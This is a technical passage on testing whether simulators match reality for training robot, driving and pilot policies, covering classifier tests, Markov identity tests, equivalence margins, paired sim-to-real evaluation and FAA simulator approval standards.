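In another experiment, they trained the arm for 100,000 steps without the correction and tracked the log ratio on its transitions. The log ratio fell steadily because the learner relied more and more on the joint that would not work in the target environment. A simulator may therefore pass a test on early records but fail one on records from the trained policy.

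A log ratio close to zero on a learner's simulated runs doesn't guarantee good performance in reality either. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* that policies trained with this correction earned less in the target environment than in training. The correction makes the learner's simulated runs resemble good runs in the target environment, but the same policy may not produce those runs there. Guo and colleagues therefore use the simulated runs as demonstrations and train another policy, through state-only imitation, to reproduce them under the target dynamics.

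If a simulator can start from any state, one classifier is enough. The analyst starts the simulator from each recorded real state, applies the recorded action and keeps the next state. Each real transition and its simulated counterpart then share a starting state and action, so they can differ only in the next state. For each pair held back from training, the classifier picks the next state it judges to be real. Guessing gets half of them right on average, and gets 527 or more out of 1,000 right less than 5 per cent of the time. The test uses held-back pairs because a classifier can memorise a small set of real transitions. Eysenbach and colleagues had to add noise to their classifiers' inputs, probably for this reason.

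### Identity tests for Markov chains

If a classifier finds no difference between two environments, they may match or the classifier may be poor. Identity tests come with a guarantee against the second possibility. They apply to Markov chains, which are sequences of states where the next state depends only on the current one. An environment driven by a fixed policy is such a chain. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017) began this line of research in *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, where the tester watches one long run and cannot choose its starting state or restart it. They assumed symmetric chains, in which moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. A braking car violates this assumption because it slows from 20 to 15 m/s without speeding up again.

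Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, dropped this assumption. Their tester knows the simulator's chain exactly and observes one run of the real one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Count the visits to each state, and reject the simulator if any count differs from the expected number by more than half.
2. For each state, list the states that came immediately after it. These are independent draws from that state's next-state probabilities, so an ordinary test for independent data can compare them with the simulator's probabilities.
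3. Accept the simulator only if every state passes.

With high probability, this procedure accepts an identical chain and rejects one whose next-state probabilities differ by more than ε in at least one state. For a smaller difference, it may do either. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the run must have a length of about

(1/π*) × max(√d/ε², t_mix)

where d is the number of states, π* is the share of time that the simulated chain spends in its rarest state, and t_mix is the number of steps it takes to forget where it started.

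For a car with 5,000 equally common states and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 35 million steps if the chain's state soon stops depending on where it started. That is 41 days of continuous driving at ten steps a second. If the rarest state occurs only once in a million steps, the figure rises to 7 billion steps, or 22 years. Wolfer and Kontorovich prove that for some chains no test can use substantially fewer steps. Learning the whole chain would take about 70 times as much data in this example, because √d in the formula becomes d.

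The theory is still developing. *Identity testing of reversible Markov chains* (2021) calls the Markov case "far from being settled", although researchers know how many samples a test needs when the samples are independent. *A Geometric Reduction Approach for Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (2023) converts the test for a reversible chain, which has the same statistics when run backwards, into a test for a symmetric chain with more states.

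The chain combines the road with the driver, which is a larger problem for imitation learning than the amount of data. A rejection may only mean that the driver behaved differently. To test the road alone, the analyst has to group the transitions by state and action and compare only the next states. The rarest state-action pair then determines how much data the test needs, and an action that the driver never takes has no data.

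### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

If the brakes fail in 1 per cent of real stops but never in the simulator, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 real stops will include no failure. The real and simulated records would then match, even though the simulator leaves out brake failure, the most important event.

An ordinary test assumes that the environments are the same unless there is strong evidence that they differ, so a lack of data favours the simulator. An equivalence test assumes instead that they differ by at least a stated margin, and whoever wants to use the simulator has to collect enough data to rule out a difference that large. In the usual version, the simulator passes if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, which limits the chance of wrongly passing it to 5 per cent.

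For example, the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 25.5 m, real stops vary with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the margin is 1 m.

| Real stops | Average difference from the simulator | 90 per cent interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 m | −1.3 to 2.5 m | No difference found | Fails |
| 100 | 0.6 m | 0.3 to 0.9 m | Difference found | Passes |
| 10,000 | 0.05 m | 0.02 to 0.08 m | Difference found | Passes |

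With five stops, the ordinary test detects no difference between the real and simulated cars, but the real car may still need 2.5 m more to stop. With 100 stops and the same average difference, the test does detect a difference, but the data rule out one as large as 2.5 m.

With 10,000 stops, the ordinary test detects a difference of 5 cm, which rarely matters. No simulator is exact, so with enough data the test will distinguish any simulator from reality. Classifiers can also detect harmless differences. Wei and colleagues trained probes that could always distinguish real camera images from simulated ones, yet the simulated images still helped the robot. A classifier's accuracy measures how easy a difference is to detect, and a harmless difference in colour can be much easier to detect than a rare brake failure.

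The margin, like the required accuracy, depends on the simulator's purpose. A margin of 1 m is strict enough for checking that braking at 30 m is safe. But braking at 26 m leaves only 0.5 m to spare, so a simulator could pass the test with the same margin and still show a safe stop where a real vehicle would collide.

A margin on the average also does not limit how often rare events occur. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n. So if an event never occurs in n trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The 20 stops without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent, at the same confidence.

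These tests need many trials when the accuracy requirement is strict. The L1 distance between two environments at a state-action pair is the sum of the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities. Small differences add up over a long run. If the L1 distance is at most ε at every pair, and the rewards are the same in both environments and lie between 0 and 1, the best policy in the simulator loses at most γε/(1 − γ) of the maximum total reward in reality. Guaranteeing a loss below 5 per cent in this way, with γ = 0.99, requires an L1 distance of no more than about 0.0005. A failure that never happens in the simulator but has a probability of 0.00025 in reality is enough to reach this limit, because it adds 0.00025 to the probability of failure and takes 0.00025 from the probability of success. Ruling out such a failure takes 3/0.00025, or 12,000, trials in which it doesn't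 occur.

That number of trials is for each state-action pair. The car with 5,000 states and two actions has 10,000 pairs, so it needs 120 million trials. Even then, each of the 10,000 conclusions has a 5 per cent chance of error. Keeping the chance of even one error below 5 per cent takes about 49,000 trials per pair, or 490 million in total.

A difference is easier to detect when it involves an event that never happens in the simulator. Suppose instead that braking works half the time in the simulator and 50.025 per cent of the time in reality. The L1 distance is again 0.0005, but successes and failures now occur in both environments. Telling the two rates apart with a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction takes about 43 million trials of that one pair.

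Engineers reduce these numbers by assuming that the pairs have something in common. If a single friction coefficient describes the whole road, a stop from one speed is also evidence about every other speed. Such assumptions make testing practical, but they must be checked too. The trials must also represent the conditions of use, since 12,000 clean stops in dry weather provide no evidence about stopping in rain.

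### Differences that the records cannot contain

Suppose all the recorded drivers brake gently, at 2 m/s². Full braking slows the car at 7.8 m/s² on a dry road with a friction of 0.8 and at 3.9 m/s² on a wet road with a friction of 0.4, so gentle braking stays within the tyres' limits and stops the car from 20 m/s in 100 m on both roads. A million such stops would produce the same likelihood score and a log ratio of zero, and would pass an equivalence test even with a tiny margin. However, a learner that trains in the dry simulator and brakes fully 30 m from an obstacle would still crash on the wet road.

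*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that a change is undetectable if it affects only state-action pairs that the recorded system never reaches. The probability of any record is the product of the starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the next-state probabilities at the state-action pairs in the record. If two environments differ only at pairs that are never reached, all these factors are the same in both, and so is the probability of every possible data set. A test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time will therefore detect the real change only 5 per cent of the time, whatever classifier it uses and however much data it has.

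Knowing how the pairs are related can sometimes help. Parikh and colleagues give a condition under which the visited pairs determine a hidden variable, which then determines the outcomes at all other pairs. For example, hard braking at 10 m/s reveals the friction, which helps predict hard braking at 20 m/s. Gentle braking doesn't reveal it, because the result is the same for both friction values.

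The remaining option is to try the missing actions, which has a cost. The policy avoids these actions because they are usually worse than the current ones if nothing has changed. Suppose each trial costs at least c when nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues show that the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by no more than the expected number of such trials. Detecting a change 80 per cent of the time with 5 per cent false alarms therefore requires at least 0.75 trials on average, at an expected cost of at least 0.75c. If a company will accept an expected loss of only £5 on trials that cost £10 each, its detection rate can't exceed 55 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Noisy results usually require many more trials than these minimums.

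Avoiding trials can lose more reward than running them. Parikh and colleagues construct an example in which an untried action improves steadily while the operator keeps using the old one. The operator regularly recalibrates the simulator, but the data never include the better action, so recalibration changes nothing. The reward lost, compared with switching at the best time, grows with the square of the length of operation.

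They also simulated 999 vending machines for 1,024 days. The operator chooses one of six order quantities for each machine, at first using a simulator fitted to past demand. Demand then rises at some machines. A machine that sells out records only the sales it had stock for, so its records don't show whether a larger order would have sold.

The table shows the percentage change in profit, compared with never updating the simulator, when unsold goods are expensive. The first two columns of results are medians over five speeds of change. Upper-confidence-bound exploration favours orders whose profit is still uncertain, and Thompson sampling acts on random guesses that fit the data so far.

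| Strategy | Demand rises at many machines | Demand rises at few machines | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate from ordinary sales | 51 | 16 | 1 |
| Randomised tests with a fixed budget | 72 | 11 | −1 |
| Upper-confidence-bound exploration | 35 | −5 | −26 |
| Thompson sampling | 50 | −42 | −95 |

Budgeted tests earned the most when many machines had changed and lost little when none had. Unrestricted exploration could be ruinous when no machine had changed, because it kept trying expensive orders. The sales records didn't show the new demand directly, but recalibration still did well because it used the simulator's model of how machines behave under low, medium and high demand. When unsold goods were cheap, no strategy gained more than about 4 per cent.

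The comparison somewhat favours the budgeted tests, because Parikh and colleagues chose their settings on nine of the 25 scenarios in each group and evaluated them on all 25, while each exploring strategy used one setting throughout. The simulation also replaced random sales with their expected values. In a check with random sales, an earlier version of the tests kept a similar lead over recalibration at 999 machines, but at 27 machines the lead shrank to between 0.8 and 4.5 per cent. The general pattern is more credible than the exact percentages, but it comes from a single simulated business.

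### Choosing the trials and limiting their risk

The missing trial for the braking car is easy to run. Stopping from 5 m/s under full braking takes 1.6 m at a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 3.2 m at 0.4, so a few hard stops in an empty car park can tell apart two roads that a million gentle stops can't. Grip on a wet road often falls with speed, so testers should work up to 20 m/s in steps instead of relying on the low-speed result.

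Ordinary driving records can be misleading even if they contain some hard braking. Suppose half the roads are wet and drivers brake hard only when the road feels dry. Every recorded hard stop then has a deceleration of 7.8 m/s², but the average would be 5.9 m/s² if drivers braked hard on all the roads. Parikh and colleagues prove that averages from such records are biased whenever the choice of action is correlated with its result. Testers avoid this by choosing at random when to brake hard.

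The list of trials should draw on the learner's behaviour as well as the expert's. The simulator log records which states the learner reaches in practice and which actions it takes there. Any state-action pair that is common in this log but missing from the real records needs a trial, including late or violent braking that an expert would avoid. The list needs updating as training continues, because the learner's behaviour can change, as it did when the learner on Eysenbach and colleagues' robot arm gradually came to depend on a joint that would fail.

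Testers can also search for the conditions in which the simulator is most wrong. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) develops such a search for a four-legged robot. Testers score each run by the margin by which it meets or misses its goal, such as the distance left in front of an obstacle. After each pair of simulated and real runs, a statistical model estimates the gap between their scores under every listed condition. The next test uses the condition where the estimate plus its uncertainty is largest. When the uncertainty is small enough, testers subtract the largest gap from the simulator's worst score. If a simulated car always stops at least 4.5 m short of an obstacle and the largest gap is 3 m, the real car should stop at least 1.5 m short on average, even in the worst listed condition. This guarantee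 assumes that the gap varies smoothly between conditions, and it may not cover unlisted hazards.

A budget can limit the cost of the trials. Parikh and colleagues fix the machines, the days and the random choice of orders before a test begins, and use the simulator to estimate the test's cost. They found that selecting tests at random worked about as well as selecting those with the highest simulated gain, so the simulator was more useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating the cost than for choosing which tests to run. However, the real loss can exceed the simulated loss by an amount that depends on the simulator's error for the tested actions, and nobody knows this error in advance.

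For a vending machine, the excess is a few unsold drinks, but for a car it could be a fatal crash, so the limits have to be physical, such as low speed and plenty of empty road. A line painted on the track can replace a real obstacle in tests of late braking, since it shows where the car would have hit. If nobody can make a trial of an action safe, a good result in the simulator is not enough reason to let the learner use that action in reality.

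## Comparing robots, drivers and pilots in simulators and in reality

Testing a simulator one transition at a time can take millions of trials. Testers can instead use paired evaluation, which takes fewer trials. They run the same policies in the simulator and in reality, from matching starting positions, and compare how often each policy succeeds. This can't prove that the simulator is equivalent to reality, but developers often have a narrower question, such as which of three policies to put on a real robot, and they can answer that directly with paired evaluation.

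### Correlation and rank violation

Suppose policy i succeeds at a rate of Sᵢ in the simulator and Rᵢ in reality, and let S̄ and R̄ be the averages over all policies. Most studies report the Pearson correlation between the two rates:

r = Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[ Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² ]

It is 1 if the points (Sᵢ, Rᵢ) lie exactly on a rising line, and close to 0 if the two rates have no linear relationship. Many studies add the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which penalises a simulator only for putting policies in the wrong order:

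violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator reverses the real order of i and j, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Confusing two almost equally good policies costs a simulator little, while preferring a bad policy to a good one costs it a lot.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which three braking policies avoid a collision, in reality and in two imaginary simulators.

| Policy | Reality | Simulator A | Simulator B |
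|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late | 30 | 90 | 94 |
| Brakes earlier | 50 | 94 | 90 |
| Brakes earliest | 70 | 98 | 98 |
| Pearson correlation | – | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | – | 0 | 0.13 |

Simulator A has perfect scores, and a developer who relies on it will pick the right policy. But that policy avoids 98 per cent of collisions in the simulator and crashes in three out of ten real runs, so Simulator A can be used to choose a policy but not to decide whether any of them is safe. Simulator B ranks the first two policies in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.2. Each of these two policies therefore has a worst violation of 0.2 and the third has none, so the average is 0.13.

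### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging simulators by this correlation instead of their realism. They scanned a room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts and imported the scans into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. Nine policies trained in simulation then had to steer a small wheeled robot to within 20 cm of a goal. Each policy made 45 runs in the room and 45 in the simulated copy. The real runs took about 40 hours.

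With Habitat's settings from a public competition that year, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. A measure that also rewards short routes gave a correlation of 0.603, but the simulator still ranked nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

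Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled walls. A simulated robot that hit an obstacle at an angle could slide along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact. Policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so a recorded route could pass through a wall and be shorter than the shortest possible route. After Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the measure that includes route length, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five.

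The new correlations are less certain than they look. With nine policies, the 95 per cent interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and the one around 0.18 from about −0.55 to 0.75. Kadian and colleagues also tried 22 combinations of sliding and motion noise, chose the one that gave the highest correlation, and reported the result on the same nine policies. The mechanism is better evidence than the correlations, since a policy that needs to slide round a corner can't do so on a robot that stops instead of sliding.

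Sliding is an example of a feature that nobody had listed. Kadian and colleagues had already matched the simulated robot's dimensions, camera angle and image size to the real one's, but this didn't reveal the fault. Several other simulators and game engines also allow sliding by default, because it makes control smoother for people. It became a problem only when trained policies started to exploit it. The search also favoured a simulator without motion noise, even though the noise model came from measurements of the same type of robot, so adding a realistic detail doesn't necessarily improve a simulator's predictions.

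### Simulators built from video

Recent simulators copy a particular workspace much more closely. Many use Gaussian splatting, which turns a video into a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) built such a copy of a robot's table and tested three policies on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and two pieces of fruit on a plate, with 15 trials per policy on each task. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.98 for the block and 0.99 for the fruit, with an MMRV of zero for both. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points too low, or one to two trials in 15, except for one policy that rarely succeeded in either environment.

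Three policies are too few for such a correlation to mean much. If the simulated and real rates were unrelated, r would still reach 0.98 about 6 per cent of the time (assuming normally distributed rates), and a random ranking of three policies would be right one time in six. Simulators also don't always give lower success rates than reality. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) found that policies tended to score slightly higher in their simulator than in reality on three of four tasks. Correcting a simulator's success rates therefore requires first measuring whether they are too high or too low.

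Sato and colleagues built their simulator mainly to produce demonstrations. A planning algorithm solves the task 50 times, and a program adapts these solutions to new object positions and keeps the adapted versions that succeed in the simulator. They fine-tuned two policies, already trained on other robot data, on these demonstrations. Unlike co-training data, the new data included no real demonstrations of the task. The table shows each policy's successes out of 15 trials on the real robot, after training on the simulated demonstrations and after training on human ones.

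| Task and policy | 100 human demonstrations on the real robot | 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Block, π0.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Block, SmolVLA | 11 | 12 |
| Fruit, π0.5 | 12 | 13 |
| Fruit, SmolVLA | 4 | 1 |

In three cases the generated demonstrations did better by a single trial, and in the fourth they did worse by three. This supports rough parity at best, even with ten times as many generated demonstrations. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower value of each generated demonstration to redundant movements and frequent turns of the wrist. Generating demonstrations is faster when many are needed. The system takes 36 minutes for the block task and 95 for the fruit before it produces anything, but each further demonstration takes a few seconds of computer time. Its total time therefore falls below a human operator's after 73 demonstrations for the block task and 168 for the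 fruit.

### Which simulator errors change the ranking

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared more policies, and on objects that are harder to simulate. The robot had to pack a plush toy into a small box, thread a rope through a clip, or push a T-shaped block. The study tested four kinds of policy, saved at several stages of training. This gave 12 to 16 versions per task, each with 16 to 27 real trials. The simulator represents an object as masses joined by springs, and tunes the springs to match a video of someone handling the object. It also corrects the colours of its images to match the robot's cameras.

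The table shows the correlation with real success when either step is missing, and for IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator that couldn't handle the toy.

| Simulator | Toy | Rope | T-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without colour correction | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Without tuned physics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| IsaacLab | – | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Physics mattered most for the toy, whose limbs have to bend into the box. For the block, wrong colours mattered far more than wrong friction. Wei and colleagues had found colour to be the least important gap, but they trained their policies on a mixture of simulated and real images. The policies here had trained only on real images, so unfamiliar colours could cause them to make mistakes. How much an error matters therefore depends on the policy's training as well as the task.

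Some of these correlations are probably high because the versions compared range from barely trained to fully trained. Differences that large are easier to detect in a simulator than the difference between two good policies.

A simulator can also closely match the real success rate while getting individual runs wrong. Zhang and colleagues replayed the real robot's recorded commands in the simulator, which removes any effect of the images. For the toy, 143 of 300 replays succeeded, compared with 131 of the real runs, a difference of only 4 percentage points. But 62 runs ended differently: 37 real failures became successes and 25 real successes became failures. These errors mostly cancel in a comparison of success rates, but they matter to an engineer who wants to know why a particular run failed.

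Even when success rates are similar, the behaviour behind them may differ. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained on real demonstrations put a spoon in a bowl in every real trial and in 80 per cent of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt. In nearly every simulated run, the robot repeatedly missed and tried again, about ten times in one example. Retrying doesn't help when a failed attempt changes the scene. In another task, the legs of a badly placed pair of glasses could fold, and success was 70 per cent in reality but zero in the simulator.

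*X2Real* reports a correlation of 0.96 across five ordinary tasks, which falls to 0.74 when three precision tasks are added. Both figures come from a single policy, so they show how closely the relative difficulty of tasks in the simulator matches that in reality, but not whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 after pooling four kinds of policy, three tasks and several levels of difficulty. Pooling can raise the correlation merely because harder conditions are harder in both environments.

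*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* separates these conditions.

*A Practical Recipe* (2026) compares five policies in three simulators and on a real robot. The policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Testers changed the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the objects. Averaged over these changes, the correlation between simulated and real results across the five policies was 0.785 in REALM, 0.725 in VLA-Arena and 0.402 in the third simulator. The correlation varied widely with the type of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the lighting or image quality changed. The real rankings are uncertain, because each policy had only five real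 runs per task and type of change.

Fine-tuning the policies on a few demonstrations from REALM raised REALM's average correlation to 0.878. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best overall agreement. With 20, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes harm a policy most, apparently because the policies had adapted too closely to it. Fine-tuning also alters the policy being tested, so a developer has to assume that the altered version still has the original's strengths and weaknesses.

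### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

An imperfect simulator can still reduce the number of real trials a policy needs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate a policy's real success rate as

(average simulated score over all cases) + (average of real minus simulated score over the paired cases)

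Suppose a braking policy avoids a collision in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated cases. Testers pick 60 of these cases at random and repeat them with a real car. The policy succeeds in 51 of the 60 in the simulator and 42 in reality, a drop of 15 percentage points. Subtracting this from 90 per cent gives an estimated real success rate of 75 per cent. The real trials alone would have given 70 per cent. The corrected estimate is higher because the 60 cases were harder than average in the simulator.

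More simulation makes the first term more precise but does nothing for the second, whose precision depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from case to case. If σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the two scores and ρ is their correlation, the variance of the difference is

σ_R² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Rσ_S

This is smaller than σ_R², the variance of the real scores alone, only if ρ is greater than σ_S/(2σ_R). When the two scores vary equally, the correlation must exceed 0.5 for the simulator to help. Because ρ is a correlation across test cases for one policy, a high correlation across policies doesn't guarantee that the simulator will help.

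Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They measured how well a policy trained only to pick up a tomato handled the other objects. The correlation between simulated and real results across objects was 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 more simulated ones, the average width of the 90 per cent confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved about a quarter of the real trials. A second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, saved about a fifth.

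Without the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer saved any trials. The policy, simulator and objects were unchanged. The other three positions were easier, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences in real performance that remained.

The confidence interval is valid only if the simulated cases represent the same range of conditions as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took the extra simulated objects from a separate library, after removing unsuitable kinds, so the validity of their intervals depends on how well that library matches the real objects.

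### Human experts in simulators

Collecting human demonstrations from a simulator requires people to perform the task inside it, which seems to work fairly well for robot arms. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an operator moves a control device and watches a video model generate the robot's camera images in real time. The model learned from about 600 recorded episodes of real robot activity per task. Three types of policy trained on 100 demonstrations from this simulator averaged 87.9, 76.2 and 73.1 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 90.3, 73.6 and 88.8 per cent when trained on 100 demonstrations from the original environments. Wang and colleagues call the two sources comparable, which fits the first two types of policy better than the third.

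Someone who controls a robot remotely has a similar job in a simulator and in reality, but a driver in a simulator doesn't feel the deceleration or face the danger of real driving. Researchers judge behaviour in driving simulators by two standards, following G. J. Blaauw's 1982 paper *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*. A simulator has absolute validity if measurements of driving, such as speed, are the same in it as on the road. It has relative validity if a change, such as a sharper bend, affects those measurements in the same direction and to a similar extent, even if the values differ.

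Wynne, Beanland and Salmon reviewed 44 comparisons of simulated and real driving in *Systematic Review of Driving Simulator Validation Studies* (2019) and found that only about half supported absolute or relative validity. Validity also depends on the measure, since a simulator may reproduce drivers' speed well but their steering badly.

People can drive either faster or slower in a simulator than on a real road. In *Driving Simulator Validation for Speed Research* (2002), Godley, Triggs and Fildes had 24 people drive an instrumented car and 20 others drive a simulator over similar roads with rumble strips. The strips affected both groups' braking before a stop sign in much the same way, but people generally drove faster in the real car. In a 2008 study of a rural road, Francesca Bella found no significant difference between real and simulated speeds at nine of 11 sites. At the other two,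 which were undemanding stretches, people drove faster in the simulator, and Bella suggested that they felt less at risk in it.

Emergency braking in a simulator can be closer to braking in reality. McGehee, Mazzae and Baldwin (2000) compared drivers' reactions to a vehicle that suddenly blocked a junction, in a simulator and on a test track. Drivers took about 2.2 seconds to brake in the simulator and 2.3 seconds on the track. At 20 m/s, that difference is 2 m of travel. But a test track, like a simulator, is safer than a public road, and the drivers knew they were in a study.

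Relative validity is enough for many road-safety studies, which compare one road design with another, but not for behaviour cloning, which copies the absolute values. Suppose the careful driver who brakes at 30 m on a dry road and 56 m on a wet one brakes 6 m later in a simulator, at 24 m and 50 m. The wet road still adds 26 m, so relative validity is perfect. But the car needs 25.5 m to stop on the dry road and 51 m on the wet one, so a learner that copies these demonstrations will crash on both.

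If the same driver also makes some real stops, the analyst can measure the 6 m difference and correct the demonstrations. The correction is reliable only for situations like the ones in the comparison. It would be hardest to check for a near-collision, where fear probably matters most and nobody can safely collect real data to compare with the simulation.

### How aviation authorities approve flight simulators

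Airline pilots do much of their training in simulators, and in the most advanced type they can qualify on a new aircraft before they fly it. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore require each simulator to pass a fixed set of tests. The tests cover manoeuvres such as take-offs, climbs, turns, engine failures and landings, each with a set tolerance. The operator feeds the control movements from a recorded flight into the simulator and compares its response with the recording. Operators repeat these tests regularly because software updates and worn parts can change the results.

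In the FAA's braking tests, the simulated aircraft's stopping time on a dry runway must be within 5 per cent of the flight-test value. On a wet runway, its stopping distance must be within 10 per cent or 200 feet (61 m). These tolerances work like equivalence margins, and they suit aircraft on long runways. A 10 per cent tolerance would be too loose for the driver who brakes at 56 m on a wet road, because a car that stops in 51 m in the simulator might need slightly more than 56 m in reality.

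Pilots also fly the simulator and judge how it handles, looks, sounds and moves. This subjective test can expose faults that nobody wrote a numerical test for, much as the navigation policies exposed sliding in Habitat. But pilots can recognise a wrong response only if they have experienced the right one, and few have been in the most dangerous situations in a real aircraft.

The numerical tests are good evidence about the dynamics in the listed manoeuvres because they use the same control movements in both environments, so differences in pilot behaviour can't be mistaken for differences in the aircraft's response. They are weaker evidence about other manoeuvres. Even the wet-runway test can compare the simulator with another model instead of with direct measurements, because the FAA accepts stopping distances calculated from dry-runway tests when no direct measurements are available.

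The list can also omit a condition that matters. In 2009, a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress then required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls, but the simulator standards did not require an accurate model of how a stalled aircraft behaves. The FAA added such requirements in 2016, along with new ones for icing and gusty crosswinds.

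None of these numerical tests measures whether pilots act in the simulator as they would in the air, and a training exercise can change how they act in both. In 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 met turbulence from another aircraft after leaving New York. The first officer moved the rudder back and forth so forcefully that the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The airline had trained its pilots with a simulator exercise in which turbulence rolled the aircraft steeply while the simulator briefly suppressed the effect of the controls. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this exercise could have led the first officer to overestimate such turbulence and encouraged him to respond too aggressively. A learner that copied accurate recordings of expert pilots in that exercise could have acquired the same habit.
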